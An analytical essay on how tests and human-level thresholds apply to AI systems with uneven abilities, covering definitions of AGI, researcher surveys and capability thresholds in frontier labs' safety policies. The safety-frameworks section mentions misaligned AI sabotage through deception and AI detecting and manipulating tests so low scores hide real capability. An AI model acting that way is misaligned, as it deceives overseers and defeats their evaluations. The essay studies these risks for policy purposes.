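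## What tests and human-level thresholds can say about an uneven system

A capability threshold has no effect until someone notices that a model has reached it, and developers usually find out by testing the model. People have long used tests to judge one another, but some of what they have learned from doing so is misleading when applied to a system with uneven capabilities.

### One success or one failure

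In 2024, some language models that could solve hard mathematical problems could not say whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. An adult who got this wrong would probably be weak at mathematics in general. How far a mistake should change our opinion depends on how often weak and strong test-takers make it:

odds of weakness after the mistake = odds before × (share of weak test-takers who make it ÷ share of strong ones who make it)

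Suppose a quarter of people who are weak at mathematics would get the question wrong, but only one in 1,000 of those who are strong. The mistake then multiplies the odds that someone is weak by 250. If half of weak models and a third of strong ones get it wrong, the same mistake by a model multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the odds were even beforehand, there is now a 0.4% chance that the person is strong at mathematics and a 40% chance that the model is. These numbers are invented, but such a mistake really is weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

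In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, yet nobody concludes that the models have human-level general intelligence. The paper advises against generalising from a test of one ability to a system's overall abilities, whether the result is a brilliant success or a bizarre failure.

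Their advice goes slightly too far, because a high score on one benchmark is good evidence of how a model ranks among other models, though much weaker evidence of how it compares with people on tasks the benchmark doesn't cover.

Image classifiers are the best-known case of silly failures. Researchers can alter a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, yet a classifier gives it a completely wrong label. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that classifiers had not learned the real concepts, and compared them to a Potemkin village. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation. They altered pictures so that a network classified a dog as a cat, for example, and labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. Then they trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it still recognised unaltered pictures far better than chance. The alterations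 must therefore have contained patterns that people cannot see but that really do go with cats.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. This is a fair point about intelligence, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to rely on a system. People have known about many of their own illusions for centuries and can design road markings and cockpits around them, but nobody has a comparable list of mistakes for a newly released model.

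A single failure also means little without knowing how many attempts it took to find. A tester who draws tasks at random can do better. If a system passes *n* random tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system passes all 300 randomly chosen tasks in a test, its overall failure rate on such tasks is probably below about 1%. But if the tasks cover ten faculties equally, there are only 30 for each, and the bound for any one faculty rises to about 10%. With people, a tester could partly make up for the missing evidence by assuming that someone good at nine faculties is probably decent at the tenth. With an uneven system, the tester needs 300 tasks for each faculty, or 3,000 in all, to get the 1% bound for all ten. Even then, the bound doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick tasks at random.

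Tests can also fail to find the upper limit of a system's strongest abilities. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks. But the model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Without an upper limit from the tests, METR learned more about what the model could do alone from its weaknesses.

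### Watching the floor and the peaks

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities, mostly focus on peaks. Morris and colleagues propose also tracking a model's general floor. They expect a higher floor to make dangerous specialities easier to develop, so a rising floor could give early warning of a peak nobody has seen yet. They also point out that a complicated attack requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a model with a high, even floor may be better able to carry one out than a model with one exceptional skill.

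A full profile would also distinguish models that are dangerous in different ways. In an example from Morris and colleagues, one model is very persuasive but often gets facts wrong, while another is good at cyberattacks and easy to talk out of its safeguards. Their average scores might be equal, but the first needs better fact-checking and the second needs better safeguards. A record of which of the strongest capabilities are improving fastest could also give power companies and banks time to strengthen their defences.

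Nobody has tested whether a system's weakest abilities improve before its strongest ones become dangerous, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how unevenness relates to actual risks. The correlations between benchmarks make the idea plausible, since models that are better at most tasks tend to be better at dangerous ones too.

The floor is also hard to measure because it depends on the number of tasks. Adding a task can lower a model's worst score but never raise it. If a model's scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the worst of ten will be about 1.5 below its average and the worst of 100 about 2.5 below. A developer who wants to know whether the floor has risen must therefore test each model on the same tasks.

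A model's general floor, its lowest score on any skill, may be a poor measure of a particular danger. Suppose an attack on a computer network requires a model to find a flaw, write code that uses it and avoid detection. The model's z-scores for these skills are +3, +2 and −1, and it scores −2 at counting objects in pictures. If its successor scores +1 at avoiding detection but still −2 at counting, the weakest skill needed for the attack has improved by two standard deviations, while the general floor has not changed. A useful warning system would therefore start from a list of dangerous plans and track the weakest ability that each one needs, leaving out steps that a human attacker could easily do instead.

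### One profile and three rules

People who speak of human-level AI rarely say how to combine a system's strengths and weaknesses. A hypothetical system might have z-scores of +3, +2, +1, −0.5 and −2 on five faculties, relative to the average adult. About 99.9% of adults would score below its best result, and about 98% would score above its worst. The table applies three possible rules for combining the scores. Its last column assumes that every score has risen, and will keep rising, by 0.5 a year.

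| Rule for "human-level" | Calculation | Result | When the system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average on most faculties | 3 of 5 scores are above zero | Pass | 2 years ago |
| Above average overall | (3 + 2 + 1 − 0.5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.7 | Pass | 1.4 years ago |
| Above average on every faculty | Lowest score is −2 | Fail | In 4 years |

Two people who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree by six years about when the system reaches human level. The disagreement would be wider if the system's abilities were more uneven or its progress were slower.

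The average is flawed because one very high score can outweigh low scores everywhere else. Suppose a pocket calculator is 20 standard deviations better than people at arithmetic and 4 worse at each of the other four faculties. Its average is +0.8, so it would count as slightly more than human-level. Clipping extreme scores, as the jaggedness index does, prevents this. The rule about most faculties also avoids the problem, but it ignores the size of every gap, so it would give the same result if the system's worst score were −20.

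Most people would fail a definition of human-level that requires every faculty to be above average. If scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, only one person in six is above average on all of five faculties, and only one in 11 on all of ten. The definition needs a lower threshold for each faculty, perhaps the level of someone who can just manage the job.

The result also depends on which humans the system is compared with. Suppose experts are 1.5 standard deviations better than average adults at everything and vary among themselves as much as adults in general do. Compared with experts, the system scores +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −2 and −3.5, and it now fails all three rules.

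### The rules behind definitions of AGI

OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Morris and colleagues quote, refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This applies the rule about most faculties to kinds of work, weighted by their economic value. A system that outperforms people at three kinds of work out of five might meet the definition or miss it, depending on whether those three account for most of the value.

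Morris and colleagues note that the value of work depends on time and place, and that AI itself will probably change it. If AI made translation almost free, translation would make up less of the value of all work, even if people used more of it. A system could therefore become better at everything it does and still get no closer to doing most of the valuable work, because the work it can't do would make up a larger share of the total value.

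Google DeepMind's 2023 classification, *Levels of AGI*, defines its levels by comparison with skilled adults. "Competent" means at least as good as the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Morris, who also led the work on the levels, and colleagues treat a system's level as its general floor, with peaks above it. But the 2023 classification requires a Competent system to reach the 50th percentile only on most cognitive tasks, so it can fall below that level on others.

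If the five z-scores in the example came from a comparison with skilled adults, the system would be a Virtuoso at its best faculty, Competent at its middle one and at most Emerging at its worst. It would count as Competent AGI if it only had to be Competent at most tasks, but not if the rating depended on its lowest score. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, also refers to "most cognitive tasks".

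Hendrycks and colleagues average a system's scores on ten abilities, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. But reaching AGI, which they set at 100%, requires full marks on all ten.

None of these definitions accounts for how much work a system can do. Toner observes that people may be able to use some AI abilities 100,000 times as intensively as others, while for some tasks it will still be hard to get even one job done. A system as good as an average programmer could run as thousands of copies, so reaching human level in one faculty may matter much more than one would expect from the score.

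### Forecasts for every task and every occupation

The choice of rule also affects forecasts. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when it would be possible to build machines that could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and those answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

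The 69-year difference is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not about when companies would replace workers.

The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to give dates for several particular jobs and name one they thought would be among the last machines could do. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job will probably give a later date for all jobs. A researcher who thinks of "every task" in the abstract may instead extend the overall trend in AI and pay little attention to the weakest faculty. This explanation fits the result, but the survey did not test it.

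The answers were closer for early dates. The researchers gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of doing every occupation by 2037. The gap between the 50% dates had also narrowed since the 2022 survey, when they were 2060 and 2164. These forecasts predate most of the progress in AI since 2023, so the dates are of limited use now, but the difference between them is still a good reason to ask forecasters exactly which abilities a system must have.

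### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Susan Schneider criticises the assumption that AI will progress from narrow systems to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. In "The Global Brain Argument", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, she describes "savant" systems, such as today's chatbots, that far exceed people in some ways and fall well short in others. She argues that even if developers fixed all their weaknesses, these systems would have to become worse at some things to match a normal person. People waiting for AI that behaves just like a person as a sign that superintelligence is coming may therefore never see it.

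That warning is convincing, but it does not rule out a single scale. A system could move up such a scale and pass the human level with an unusual mix of strengths, as a hiker can pass three-quarters of the way up a mountain by an unusual path. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this comparison and then reject the scale as well. In their view, the mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

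1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments.
2. There are a great many goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to list them all and decide how much each should count.
4. Abilities in different areas are often only weakly related, so a single number discards a great deal of information.
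5. Therefore, no single scale can rank all intelligent systems without being arbitrary.

The first premise is a definition, and others are possible. Someone might care about how quickly a system learns rather than what it can do now. The definition allows for this by counting a task as a success even if it takes practice. The second premise is hard to deny. In the paper's examples, people would fail at almost all their plans in the deep sea or between the stars, and a dolphin would be unfair to call us stupid for doing badly in its environment.

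On the third premise, they imagine that one method gives a system an intelligence of 3.56 and another, just as plausible, gives it a very different score. This can certainly happen, but it doesn't always matter. If one system is better than another at everything, it comes out ahead however much each ability counts. The verdict can be fairly stable for uneven systems too. In the example with five faculties, suppose the worst one counts for a share *w* of the total and the other four share the rest equally. Their average is 1.375, so the overall score is:

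−2*w* + 1.375 × (1 − *w*)

This stays above zero until *w* reaches about 41%. Anyone who calls the system subhuman overall would have to argue that one of the five faculties deserves more than two-fifths of the weight. There may be good grounds for this if the faculty is, say, memory.

The fourth premise is weak for comparisons among AI models, whose benchmark scores largely rise and fall together, but much stronger for comparisons between models and people.

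The conclusion therefore holds for an exact, universal scale, but people can still make useful comparisons for a stated purpose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for such comparisons, since they describe general intelligence as a matter of degree that depends on which goals and environments are of interest.

They also object to using people as the standard. They argue that the standard shifts, because people stopped regarding chess as a sign of intelligence after computers mastered it. They also find it hard to defend in principle, since apes presumably have general intelligence even though they do badly at human tasks such as spelling. This is a good objection to treating human performance as a natural law of minds, but employers and regulators have a more practical reason to compare AI with people, since people do the work now.

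Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that people will keep outperforming AI at some things as long as the two have different architectures is less secure. A different architecture makes a different profile of abilities likely, but even an AI system's weakest abilities could still exceed human level.

### What human-level thresholds are good for

An arbitrary threshold can still be useful. A fixed voting age is easier to apply than a judgement about each voter, even though people don't suddenly become wise on their 18th birthday. Most people also have some idea of what an average adult or a good nurse can do, but not of what a score of 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 means.

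Human-level thresholds also help identify when an AI system could replace a person. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems will tend to work alongside people, who remain better at whatever the system does badly. They expect systems with more even abilities to affect employment less until AI becomes cheaper than human labour, and then to replace people rapidly. This is a hypothesis, but it gives governments a reason to monitor a system's weakest abilities, because improving them could allow it to replace the people it now helps.

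A threshold for judging whether a system can replace a worker should cover the tasks in that worker's job. A system can replace a translator without being able to drive, but not if it mistranslates dosages on medicine labels once a week. The system's weakest ability among those the job requires should be compared with that of a competent person in the job.

The general floor also matters. Morris and colleagues argue that even brilliant mathematics would have limited effects on society without some minimum of memory or planning. Chess programs support this, since they have been superhuman for decades and have changed little outside chess. But Morris and colleagues also warn that a system with a moderately high floor and the right strengths could transform society well before any system meets the stricter definitions of AGI. A government that waits for AGI before acting could therefore act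 too late.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines human roles with specific harms in its thresholds. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has four main thresholds, one of which a system can meet in either of two ways. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Threshold | Where the line is | What defines it | How an uneven system might cross it |
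|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | A specific harm | Early, with only a few strong abilities |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team no longer needs one of the few leading specialists | A specific harm and a human role | Late, or suddenly when one weakness disappears |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | People rely heavily on AI that has wide access and some ability to act alone and deceive | A specific harm and how people use AI | Unnoticed, if people give an existing model more access |
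| Automated research, by replacement | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Human roles | Late or never, because one missing ability is enough to fail |
| Automated research, by acceleration | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A measured result | Unnoticed at first, because the evidence comes afterwards |

The sabotage threshold is unusual because it depends partly on what people do with a model. A company could cross it without training a new model, by giving an existing one access to more of the company's systems. According to the policy, a developer's case for safety may at first rest largely on what its models cannot do. That case becomes weaker whenever someone fixes one of those limitations. Anthropic also notes that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, in which case a low score might not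 reflect a real limitation.

The list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports cyber tests and describes safeguards against misuse. Finding software flaws is one of the clearest cases of a single AI ability being ahead of the rest. A threshold for it would have to cover that ability alone, because AI would take much longer to meet a threshold that required it to replace a whole security team.

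#### Replacing a rare specialist

Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model above CB-1, because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but below CB-2, which concerns replacing rare expert talent. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5. It said Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses it had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1.

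Mythos 5.2, released in November, shows such a profile more clearly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on two demanding scientific scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

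No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was fast and very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it showed weaker judgement, citing work that was only loosely relevant and overestimating how new its ideas were.

The CB-2 threshold concerns what a well-funded team could achieve with a model's help, so this weakness should keep a model below CB-2 only if such a team cannot make up for it. The teams' low feasibility scores suggest that they could not, and the highest-rated report came from a team of experts. A team with six months instead of 16 hours might catch more of the model's mistakes.

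Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2, but he expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' failings and doubts that tests of this kind will reveal the change in advance. His worry is reasonable, because when one weakness keeps a system below the threshold, fixing that weakness can push it over, even after several models in a row have fallen short. Anthropic would get more warning if it published a score for each ability that CB-2 requires and the score at which it would no longer consider a weakness disqualifying. Mowshowitz also asks the company to say what higher numbers would have triggered the threshold.

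#### Doubling the pace of AI research

Anthropic can declare its threshold for automated research met even if no model can replace its staff. It can do so if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

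Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold in a year, which multiplies to a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because twice the input may produce less than twice the progress.

An uneven system can cross this line long before it could replace a research team, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that its progress had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the sequence:

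- **August:** Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2.
- **2 November:** In a prospectus for investors, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** The system card for Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The company did not consider that the model had met the acceleration threshold either, though it was uncertain.
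- **10 November:** In a new version of the prospectus, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. In its own tests, METR (2026) similarly found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic would have had no threshold to report if the policy had required AI to replace every researcher.

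The acceleration could still have gone unnoticed for some time. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Benchmark results come at the end of the research that produced a model, so the faster research is already months old by the time they show faster progress. Letting the company act on forecasts reduces the delay, but outsiders can check forecasts less easily than results.

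Outside reviewers disagreed with Anthropic about the timing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra (2026) read METR's later assessment and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had been crossed. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

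The evidence is too imprecise to distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. In the policy's example of 9-fold yearly progress, an acceleration of 1.97 would give a 76-fold gain and an acceleration of 2 would give an 81-fold gain, while the range from 1.3 to 3 would give gains from 17-fold to 729-fold. With a range this wide, acceleration might already have reached 3 by the time a company was sure it had reached 2.

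Most outsiders cannot check the decision. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the public sees the threshold and the verdict with little of the evidence that connects them.

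It is also unclear what the announcement requires. Under the policy, an outside expert must review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic based the announcement on future models and the overall trend, so it did not say which model, if any, now counts as highly capable. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

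#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two frameworks from 2025 also combine human roles, specific harms and measured results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model meets the lower self-improvement threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. An uneven system could meet this threshold fairly early, because an assistant can be useful without being able to do the whole job.

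The higher threshold requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A model could miss the first condition because of poor judgement and still help OpenAI meet the second. The second condition, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, depends on results that arrive after the research, as Anthropic's acceleration threshold does.

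Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 includes thresholds for helping with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also has two thresholds for AI research, one for substantially accelerating it and another for automating the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. If "any" means every such team, a system that could do all the work of nine teams out of ten would not meet the second threshold.
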